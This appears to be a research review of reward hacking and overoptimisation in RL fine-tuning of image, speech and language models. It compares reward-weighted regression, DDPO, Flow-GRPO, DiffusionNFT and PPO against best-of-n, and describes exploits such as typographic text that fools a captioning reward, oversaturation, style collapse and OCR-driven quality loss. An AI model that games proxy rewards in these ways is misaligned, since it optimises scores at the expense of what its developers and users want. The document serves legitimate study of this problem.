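Huang and colleagues call the extreme form of this *coverage collapse*. They construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and plain REINFORCE drives that answer's probability to an exponentially small value while the average reward rises steadily. The probability recovers only after exponentially many steps. The gradients are exact, so sampling error doesn't cause the collapse. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal model is too weak to stop the collapse. This is a worst-case construction, so it doesn't establish how often large models behave this way.

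Under a proxy reward, though, an exploit is simply the highest-scoring answer. Coverage collapse could lead a model to learn common, fairly good honest outputs instead of a rare exploit, which would make the model look resistant to reward hacking. For the same reason, it would have missed a rare, excellent honest solution.

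## Did policy gradients exploit image rewards more than reward-weighted regression in the first direct tests?

The first direct tests date from 2023 and used image generators. In one, a policy gradient raised every reward tested further than reward-weighted regression did, and it also produced the most striking exploits. But the researchers didn't compare the two methods' images when they had reached the same reward. A second test checked both kinds of training against an independent score, and the policy gradient made better images. These results show that policy gradients were stronger optimisers, but they don't establish whether policy gradients hacked more for a given gain in reward.

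### One action or fifty

The diffusion model in the main experiment turned random noise into a picture in 50 steps. Write $c$ for the prompt and $x_s$ for the picture with $s$ steps still to go, so that $x_{50}$ is pure noise and $x_0$ is the finished image. At each step the network predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner picture, $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds a little new noise with a fixed variance $v_s$:

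$$x_{s-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_s, c, s),\; v_s I\big)$$

The formula for a normal distribution gives the probability of a single step. The probability of the finished image is hard to compute because it requires adding up the probabilities of the countless sequences of intermediate pictures that could end in that image.

RWR treats the finished image as one action. It adds noise to that image and trains the network to remove it, so it has only the approximate log-probability mentioned earlier. DDPO treats each step as an action. It stores the intermediate pictures from every sample and moves the parameters along

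$$r(x_0,c)\sum_{s=1}^{50}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{s-1}\mid x_s,c)$$

The reward arrives only after the last step, and every step gets the same credit for it. Black and colleagues first normalize the reward by subtracting the prompt's running average and dividing by its standard deviation.

RWR can therefore train on any image, including real photographs. DDPO needs the intermediate pictures, which exist only for images the model generated itself.

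### DDPO against RWR

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, on three rewards. "Compressibility" favored images with small file sizes after JPEG compression, and "incompressibility" favored images with large ones. The third reward was the score from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompts were animal names, 398 for the two file-size rewards and 45 for the aesthetics reward.

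Each round of RWR generated 10,000 images and made 400 gradient updates. Each iteration of DDPO generated 256 images and made one update, or four in a variant that clips its updates as PPO does. One RWR variant used exponential weights, and the other kept only the top 10% of images for each prompt. For a given number of scored images, DDPO achieved higher values of all three rewards than either RWR variant. The clipped DDPO variant did slightly better than the plain one, and the two RWR variants did about equally well.

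DDPO outperformed RWR despite making fewer updates. With 50,000 scored images, RWR makes 2,000 updates in five rounds, while clipped DDPO makes about 780 updates in about 195 iterations. But each DDPO update uses all 50 denoising steps of every image in the batch, so it gets more training signal from each image.

The tie between the two kinds of RWR is surprising. The exponential weights favored high-scoring images only slightly, giving an image 1.22 times the weight of one that scored one unit lower. If the rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, five exact rounds of this weighting would raise the average by 1, while five perfect rounds of top-10% filtering would raise it by about 4.5. Since the two performed alike in practice, at least one of them probably fell far short of its ideal. The main limit was probably how well the diffusion model fit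 the selected images, so the RWR curves are poor evidence of how much reward weighting could raise rewards with a better fit.

Black and colleagues also tested whether stale samples limited RWR's performance by drawing fewer images per round and refreshing them more often. This improved results up to a point and then made them worse. The test was flawed because the number of updates per round stayed the same, so smaller sets of images were reused more. With 128 images in a batch, 400 updates go over a set of 10,000 images about five times, but over a set of 1,000 about 51 times. Overfitting may therefore explain the decline when images were refreshed most often. RWR never reached DDPO's final reward at any setting, so stale samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The remaining possible explanations are the update rule and the exact step probabilities, which the experiment changed together.

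The size of the lead on the aesthetic reward is less certain. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, report that the original DDPO paper's aesthetic results came from a buggy implementation. They give a corrected score of 7.4, which Black obtained in a new run after 50,000 scored images.

### The exploits

When Black and colleagues trained for incompressibility, DDPO's images eventually lost all recognisable content and became high-frequency noise. This reward measures file size directly, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. Noise makes very large files, so any method that increases file size enough will end up with something like it. If an RWR model trained for incompressibility still produces recognisable animals, the simplest explanation is that it has optimised the reward less.

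The second exploit did fool a learned model. LLaVA, a model that takes in images and text, described each picture, and the reward was a text-similarity score for how well the description covered the prompt. On prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, DDPO learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which writing in an image overrides what the image shows.

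Training on LLaVA's descriptions also made nearly all the pictures more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals riding bicycles or playing chess may appear mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is correct, the shift in style would be a mild form of reward hacking.

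These exploits aren't evidence that DDPO hacks more than RWR, because Black and colleagues ran the LLaVA reward only with DDPO. Their sample images can't settle the question either, because they hand-picked the last checkpoint for each method before its images began to deteriorate, which hides any difference in how badly the methods fail later. They state that they chose not to study overoptimisation.

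The researchers made one small measurement of reward exploitation. They trained a DDPO model on four prompts with ImageReward, a reward model built from human judgements of images, and scored the results with the aesthetics predictor. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had dropped for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". They judged the drop neither severe nor unreasonably fast. They did not include a model trained with reward-weighted regression in this comparison.

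### Oversaturated pictures from reward weighting

Reward-weighted training also had a quality problem, which researchers found before DDPO existed. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated about 27,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 from prompts that specified colours, numbers and backgrounds, such as "two green dogs on the table". People labelled each image as a good or bad match to its prompt, and a reward model was trained to predict those labels. Lee and colleagues then ran one round of reward-weighted training, using the raw reward as the weight.

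Nine raters compared the new model with the original on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven raters preferred the new model for matching the prompt better. The original did slightly better on image quality, 15% to 10%. The new model produced oversaturated, unrealistic images for some prompts, and it sometimes duplicated objects or produced less varied images.

The damage depended heavily on what else was in the training data. Lee and colleagues measured the damage with FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones.

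| Training images | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Adding 16,000 unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Adding 625,000 images from the original training data | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Of the three trained models, the one with the lowest reward has by far the worst FID. Reward hacking would normally make quality worse as the reward rises. These figures are more consistent with overfitting to a small, narrow set of pictures.

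### Was the fixed dataset to blame?

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, attributed the loss of quality to training on a fixed set of images from the original model. Several of them had worked on the earlier paper, which suggested reinforcement learning as a next step. They used ImageReward as the proxy reward and trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "a green colored rabbit". The supervised version trained on 20,000 images from the original model, while DPOK, the policy gradient method, trained on 20,000 images drawn from the model as it changed.

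The two versions used different KL-based penalties. DPOK penalised the reverse KL at each denoising step on fresh samples. The supervised version penalised differences between the new and original models' predictions on the fixed images.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPOK both raised ImageReward, and DPOK raised it more on every prompt. The supervised models scored lower than DPOK on the aesthetics predictor, and on some prompts lower than the original model. In side-by-side comparisons, eight human raters consistently preferred DPOK's images for both quality and match to the prompt. In this comparison, the method with the higher proxy reward also did better on two independent checks.

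Fan and colleagues also ran DPOK on larger sets of prompts, without a supervised model for comparison. On 104 prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On another 183 prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. Neither run shows overoptimisation as measured by the aesthetic score.

The fixed dataset may not have caused these problems. Lee and colleagues attributed them to labellers who had mainly judged whether a picture matched its prompt, to narrow data, and to using only a small part of the original training images. They also thought the oversaturated colours probably came from similar pictures getting high marks in the training set. If so, the oversaturation was reward hacking, and scoring fresh samples with the same reward model would not have fixed it.

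One of their experiments suggests that the reward was not the main cause of the quality loss. They generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest reward. Raters preferred these to randomly chosen images for their match to the prompt, with no loss of quality. This selection can make an image up to four times as common. For a prompt with an average reward of 0.43, one exact round of their reward weighting would make an image with a reward of 1 only about 2.3 times as common. So selecting images by this reward, at least at this strength, did not lower their quality, while training on it did. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the trained model's images still beat the selected ones on matching the prompt, 20% to 10%, though they lost on quality, 3% to 20%.

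But a larger fixed dataset also reduced the damage. Adding the 16,000 unlabelled images in the table lowered FID and raised the reward, even though they also came from the original model. The narrowness of the data seems to have mattered at least as much as its age.

When Fan and colleagues removed the KL penalty from DPOK on the green rabbit prompt, the policy gradient also produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. This result comes from one prompt, with scores averaged over 50 images per model, but it shows that the problem can arise even when the model trains on fresh samples rather than a fixed dataset. In the supervised version, the penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward, and a strong penalty lowered it greatly.

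Black and colleagues found another problem with training on fresh samples. Stable Diffusion makes each image by combining a prediction that uses the prompt with one that ignores it, in proportions set by a "guidance weight". When they trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, filtered fine-tuning worked for one round and then deteriorated quickly. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight poorly tuned, so the model made worse images, which then became the training data for the next round. They fixed the problem by training on the combined prediction. A fixed dataset would also have avoided this feedback loop.

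A later test on speech suggests the same. In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) trained WaveGrad 2, a text-to-speech diffusion model, with several methods, all on fresh samples. The reward was a network's prediction of how people would rate the sound from 1 to 5. A second network, not used in training, evaluated the results.

| Method | Trained reward | Separate judge | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
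| Original model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| RWR | 2.18 | 3.00 | 8.9 |
| DDPO | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| DPOK | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |

RWR and DDPO both made the speech noisy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not limiting how far the models moved from the original. The trained reward fell as well, so this wasn't reward hacking. It fell less with DDPO than with RWR, but DDPO did slightly worse with the separate judge, which could be a faint sign of exploitation. DDPO had a much lower word error rate, which measures how much of the text a speech recogniser gets wrong.

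On this evidence, the fixed dataset was at most partly to blame. Narrow data and weak restraint also did damage, and neither is specific to RWR.

### A stronger optimiser, or one that hacks more?

DPOK comes closest to a fair comparison from 2023, and it favours the policy gradient. But it compared the two methods at the same number of images, not at the same reward. The supervised models may have looked worse because they were narrower or had a less effective penalty, rather than because of their update rule.

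There is also evidence that how strongly a method optimises the reward matters more than whether it uses a policy gradient. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the denoising steps, which requires a differentiable reward. Their method raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to deficiencies in the reward.

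In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on one reward and plotted its score on a second reward against its score on the first. This kind of measurement was missing for DDPO. It makes it possible to compare methods at equal proxy reward, although the second reward is also a learned model and may share some of the first one's mistakes.

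DDPO learned faster per scored image with 100 updates for every 256 images than with 2, but it also overoptimised more. The two runs also had different learning rates, so the number of updates may not be the only cause. At an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO's pictures had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish".

Zhang and colleagues' own policy gradient method, TDPO, estimates a separate reward for each denoising step instead of giving every step the final score. Every ten rounds of sampling, an extended version called TDPO-R also resets the active neurons in the network that makes these estimates. Both did better than DDPO on rewards they had not trained on, and the resets worked better than a KL penalty. Policy gradient methods can therefore overoptimise by noticeably different amounts at the same proxy reward, so DDPO's behaviour may not be typical of them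 all.

Zhang and colleagues did not include RWR. A matched test would be simple to run, because DDPO passes every reward level that RWR reaches. Researchers could take the DDPO checkpoint whose reward equals RWR's final reward and ask people to rate images from both models. They would also need to vary the number of updates per image, since RWR made 400 updates on each set of 10,000 images and DDPO made four on each set of 256.

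## Does the same ranking hold for newer image and video models?

On newer image generators, a policy gradient again raises the trained reward further than reward-weighted regression (RWR), and DPO also beats RWR. But some of the strongest recent methods use a supervised loss and outperform the policy gradient, so reinforcement learning doesn't always rank above supervised methods. The same experiments show that the choice of reward and the KL penalty strongly affect reward hacking, but they offer much less evidence on whether one update rule leads to more hacking than another. All of them use still images, so they don't show whether the ranking holds for video.

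### How Flow-GRPO adds randomness

Many recent image and video generators use *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $\varepsilon - x_0$. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. The starting noise determines the whole path, which is a problem for policy gradient methods because they require the model to make random choices, so that they can compare the choices' rewards and compute their probabilities.

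Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the fixed path with a random one:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $\sigma_t\,dw$ is fresh noise. The middle term compensates for the noise, so that the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same as before. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so GRPO can compute its probability as DDPO does for a denoising step. The KL penalty for each step is then the squared distance between the two models' average predictions, divided by twice the variance. Too little noise makes the reward rise slowly, and far too much makes the images so bad that they get no reward.

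Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model with 2.5 billion parameters, separately on three rewards. They generated 24 images per prompt during training. Using 10 steps per image instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times faster. The GenEval reward uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. The OCR reward measures how closely the writing in a picture matches the requested text. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

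### RWR falls behind again

An appendix to the Flow-GRPO paper compares the method with three alternatives on PickScore and GenEval. Two of them, Flow-RWR and Flow-DPO, come from a 2025 paper, *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, which shares several authors with the Flow-GRPO paper. Each method handles a group of images differently.

| Method | Use of each group | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|
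| Fine-tuning | copies the best image | improves over time |
| Flow-RWR | copies every image, weighted by a softmax of its reward | does not improve |
| Flow-DPO | prefers the best image to the worst | improves over time; fresh samples beat fixed ones |
| Flow-GRPO | reinforces above-average images and suppresses the rest | highest, by a large margin |

Liu and colleagues ran each alternative to Flow-GRPO offline, with samples from the original model, and online, refreshing the sampling model every 40 steps. Online DPO came second overall. RWR still did poorly with fresh samples, so a fixed dataset can't be the only cause of its poor results. The online comparison is imperfect because the alternatives trained on samples up to 40 steps old, while Flow-GRPO used samples from the latest policy.

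The methods also differed in how strongly they favored high-scoring images. If the PickScores for a prompt have a standard deviation of half a point, one exact round of copying the best of 24 images would raise the average by almost a full point, while exponential weighting with $\tau=1$ would raise it by only a quarter of a point. Liu and colleagues searched over DPO's main setting but describe no search over RWR's temperature, so RWR's weighting may have been too weak. Weak weighting alone would only slow RWR's improvement, however, so the flat curve suggests that the network also failed to fit the weighted images well enough to benefit from them.

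This comparison covers performance on the trained tasks. The paper gives image-quality scores only for the original model and Flow-GRPO, and discusses diversity only for Flow-GRPO. The comparison therefore shows which method increased the trained reward most, as the DDPO comparison did two years earlier, but not whether Flow-RWR's images would have looked better or worse than Flow-GRPO's at the same PickScore.

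An older paper, *PRDP* (2024), isolates the effect of fresh samples by running the same method offline and online. The method trains a diffusion model to predict the difference in reward between two images. The online version matched the offline version's final reward in about 10 epochs and then kept improving. This held whether the reward was PickScore or HPSv2, another model of human preference.

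DPO can also improve quickly at first and then get worse. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) adapted both GRPO and online DPO to FUDOKI, a flow model that generates images from discrete tokens. With PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty, the DPO version's score rose faster at first, then declined steadily after 700 steps. The score that fell was the trained reward itself, so this wasn't overoptimisation. The DPO loss compared the model with its latest sampling version instead of the original, so it didn't limit how far the model could drift from the original overall. But the GRPO run had no such limit either, and it kept improving. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that training could collapse if DPO's restraint on each update was too weak.

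### What the KL penalty preserved

Flow-GRPO's most useful evidence on reward hacking comes from training with and without a KL penalty. The task score in the table is the trained reward on test prompts. The other columns come from DrawBench, a broad set of prompts not used in training. DeQA is a model that detects distortion and damaged texture, and UnifiedReward is another model of human preference.

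| Trained reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
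| OCR | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval runs allow a comparison at equal proxy reward, which the 2023 experiments lacked. Both reach 0.95, but the DeQA score falls to 2.77 without the penalty and stays at 4.01 with it. The same update rule and reward can therefore badly damage image quality or leave it nearly intact at the same GenEval score.

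With PickScore as the reward, training without the penalty made the pictures converge on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this. Image quality held up even without it, probably because PickScore overlaps with the scores used to check quality. None of the columns in the table measures variety, so the collapsed model would look like a success from its scores alone.

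Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, because with the penalty the model reached the same reward and kept its quality, but needed longer training. This seems to contradict the earlier idealised result that an unpenalised run stopped at the right moment matches a penalised one. That result assumes training follows the exact tilt, which multiplies the probabilities of any two images with the same reward by the same factor. It would therefore leave the mix of sharp and blurry pictures at each reward level unchanged. On object positions, the weakest GenEval category, accuracy rose from 24% to 99%. If every prompt started at 24%, an exact tilt would achieve this with a KL divergence of only about 1.4 nats from the starting model.

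The model could therefore probably have reached the same accuracy without losing quality. The loss also appeared on prompts outside the training set, so it must have spread through the parameters that all prompts share. The unpenalised model seems to have drifted in ways that don't affect its GenEval score, and the KL penalty limited that drift. However, the penalty slows early training, so the unpenalised run may have reached 0.95 well before its last checkpoint, and stopping it there might have preserved some of the quality.

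Training without a penalty doesn't always do this much harm. Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI on GenEval with and without one, and both runs reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps. The penalty improved most of the other scores, but without it five still rose above the original model's and only the aesthetic score fell slightly. This may be partly because FUDOKI ran without guidance, which usually sharpens an image, so its other scores had more room to rise.

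*GARDO* (2025) reports that applying the penalty to about 10% of samples is enough to prevent hacking, if those are the samples whose reward is most uncertain. It estimates this uncertainty with additional reward models. If most of the exploitation happens where the reward model is least reliable, restraining the other samples mainly slows learning. However, Liu and colleagues saw occasional hacking on certain prompts even with a penalty.

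### Supervised losses that overtake GRPO

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, trained the same Stable Diffusion model with a supervised loss on its own fresh samples. The method adds noise to a finished image, as ordinary training does, so it needs neither random generation steps nor their probabilities. It rescales each reward to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with the average image for a prompt at 0.5. The loss then combines a positive part, weighted by $r$, and a negative part, weighted by $1-r$. For a single image, the two parts together pull the model's prediction towards

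$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(u - v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that produced the samples, $u$ the velocity that leads to this image, and $\beta$ a constant that sets the step size. An above-average image attracts the prediction, a below-average one repels it, and an average one leaves it alone. The loss is supervised, but its coefficients have the same signs as those of a policy gradient with a baseline.

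DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT ran between 3 and 25 times faster. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative part of its loss, the reward collapsed almost at once. The remaining loss was a kind of reward-weighted regression that still gave an average image half the maximum weight. Copying good images can still work, however, since Flow-GRPO's fine-tuning baseline copied only the best of 24 and improved. The difference may be due to this stricter selection or to sample quality, because DiffusionNFT generates images without guidance.

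Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlowAWR*, come even closer to RWR. They replace DiffusionNFT's coefficient with

$$A_i = \frac{\exp(R_i/\gamma)}{\text{group average of }\exp(R/\gamma)} - 1$$

where $R_i$ is the image's reward and $\gamma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. This is the exponential weight from RWR, scaled to average 1, with 1 subtracted. With unlimited data the subtraction changes nothing, because the errors $u - v_{\text{old}}$ average to zero, and Fu and colleagues derive both methods from the same tilted distribution. Yet FlowAWR learned two to five times faster than DiffusionNFT, while Flow-RWR had made no progress in the earlier comparison. RWR's ideal target is therefore unlikely to be what holds it back. Subtracting 1 stops the average image from pulling the network around, and tying $\gamma$ to the spread of the rewards keeps the weights from becoming nearly equal.

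Fu and colleagues also took models trained on a single reward and scored them on measures not used in that training. In the table, HPS is version 2.1 of the human preference score.

| Trained reward | Method | Task score | HPS | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original, no guidance | GenEval 0.24, OCR 0.12, PickScore 19.90 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| None | original, with guidance | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.75 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
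| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.98 | 0.240 | 4.99 | 0.40 |
| GenEval | FlowAWR | 0.98 | 0.252 | 5.09 | 0.43 |
| OCR | DiffusionNFT | 0.98 | 0.168 | 4.79 | −1.27 |
| OCR | FlowAWR | 0.975 | 0.193 | 5.00 | −0.78 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 23.82 | 0.316 | 6.19 | 1.31 |
| PickScore | FlowAWR | 24.12 | 0.315 | 6.28 | 1.36 |

The OCR runs are clear cases of reward hacking. With both methods, the model learned to render text almost perfectly, but all three outside scores fell below even those of the unguided original. The GenEval runs are harder to judge. HPS and ImageReward rose and only the aesthetic score fell relative to the unguided original, where training began, but all three scores fell relative to the original with guidance, which is how people would normally use it.

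At almost the same OCR and GenEval scores, FlowAWR did less damage than DiffusionNFT. Fu and colleagues call this reduced reward hacking, which is fair because the scores are so close. But DiffusionNFT's OCR result used settings chosen for that task. With its general settings, it reached only 0.89 on OCR, and its ImageReward was higher, at −0.92 instead of −1.27. Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from how aggressively their developers tuned them for the target task.

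On DrawBench, Flow-GRPO's released model had a PickScore of 23.50, compared with 24.09 and 24.29 for the supervised methods, DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR. The supervised methods also had higher aesthetic scores, but HPS was about 0.316 for all three. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 0.280 for Flow-GRPO, 0.272 for DiffusionNFT and 0.275 for FlowAWR, compared with 0.285 for the original model with guidance. So the supervised methods raised the proxy further, but some of the extra gain didn't appear in other measures. These are small differences between automatic scores, and human ratings could easily give a different result.

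Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five rewards at once (GenEval, OCR, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS), and it also improved on three scores left out of training. It scored 6.01 on aesthetics, 1.49 on ImageReward and 3.49 on UnifiedReward, compared with 5.36, 0.85 and 3.03 for the original model with guidance. This isn't a fair test against Flow-GRPO's single-reward models, because five rewards together are harder to exploit than one.

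FlowAWR keeps updating its reference model, as DiffusionNFT does, so drift can accumulate in both. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* shows that models trained with DiffusionNFT tended to generate images with plain white backgrounds. Adding an adaptive KL penalty towards the initial model reduced this while keeping the rewards high. Although fresh samples help, sampling from the very latest model made the reward rise quickly and then collapse in both DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR. Sampling from a version that lagged behind avoided the collapse.

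*Advantage-weighted matching*, another 2025 method, weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by how far each image scores above or below average. Fu and colleagues compared it with FlowAWR only on the reward used in training and the amount of compute needed, so their comparison doesn't show which method leads to more reward hacking.

Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) changes the restraint on the model instead of the update rule. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe it as using a forward KL divergence towards a dataset. Unlike the usual reverse KL, this penalises the model for every kind of picture in the data that it stops making. In practice, the model continues to train on the data with the ordinary loss, much as Lee and colleagues mixed original training images into reward-weighted training.

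### What the exploits look like

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) set out to classify the exploits. They trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards. Janus-Pro generates a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text.

Training on the human preference score HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate objects and layouts. The run's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, training produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier improvement, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

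Every reward also left structural errors in place, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such an error, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. They counted ties as half correct when calculating accuracy.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
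|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-matching judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

These figures weaken the reassuring results for Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues used the aesthetic score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward to check for reward hacking. On this test, DeQA did no better than chance at detecting structural errors, and the aesthetic score did worse. DeQA clearly detects some kinds of damage, since its score fell so far in the unpenalised GenEval run. But a model could begin to draw extra limbs without its DeQA score changing much, so steady scores are better evidence against blur than against malformed bodies.

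Hong and colleagues built another reward by asking a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and refined the question using about 200 labelled images. It scored the clean picture higher 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS during training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The original Janus-Pro scored 0.36 for realism on the same benchmark, lower than any of the models trained on the flawed rewards. By this measure, those models had become better at making pictures even though they had also learned to exploit their rewards.

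## In language models, does filtered fine-tuning hack less than PPO or GRPO?

Experiments on language models don't show that filtered fine-tuning hacks less than PPO or GRPO at the same proxy reward. One round of filtering often changes a model so little that it can barely exploit errors in the reward. Repeated rounds on fresh samples can raise the reward as far as PPO does, but they can also make the model collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The evidence is thin because most studies compare the methods only on the training reward or something close to it. Two of the comparisons that favour filtering also used PPO runs that were probably weak.

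### Best-of-n and PPO against a gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the most careful measurements in 2022, when they compared PPO with best-of-n sampling. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, and trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of those labels. In the main experiments, they either sampled many answers from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and kept the one the proxy scored highest, or trained the language model against the proxy using PPO without a KL penalty.

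Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gold reward, counted from zero at the base model, and $d$ is the square root of the reverse KL from the base model. $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly further movement erodes them, with separate values for each method. The formulas peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak further out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula can't hold very close to the base model, where its slope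 would be infinite.

These curves are averages, and the scores for single questions are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers. When given 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. When given 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

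Whether PPO or best-of-n looks safer depends on whether they are compared at equal KL or at equal proxy reward. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and also far more before the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n is therefore ahead at a small KL, but PPO may still be improving at a KL where best-of-n has passed its peak. Most of this difference disappears at equal proxy reward. PPO had a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

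PPO's large KL divergence also shows that it did not follow the idealised path described earlier in the report. An exponential tilt achieves a given proxy reward with the least possible KL, and best-of-n comes close to that minimum. Much of PPO's movement therefore must not have increased the proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues also varied PPO's KL penalty and found that its effect on the gold reward was "akin to early stopping", because the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the base model. At a given KL, a penalised run had a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings, which were mostly defaults. In the Flow-GRPO results on images, by contrast, the penalty preserved image quality at the same task score. One possible reason for the difference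 is that Flow-GRPO's object-detection reward doesn't measure most of what makes a picture good, so unrewarded drift could do a lot of damage, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained to predict the whole gold reward.

A 2026 update, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, but leaves policy training for future work.

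### From best-of-n to filtered fine-tuning

Best-of-n involves no training, but it shows what one perfect round of filtered fine-tuning would do. Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to each prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest proxy reward. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the trained model would have the same output distribution as best-of-16, and therefore the same KL, proxy reward and gold reward.

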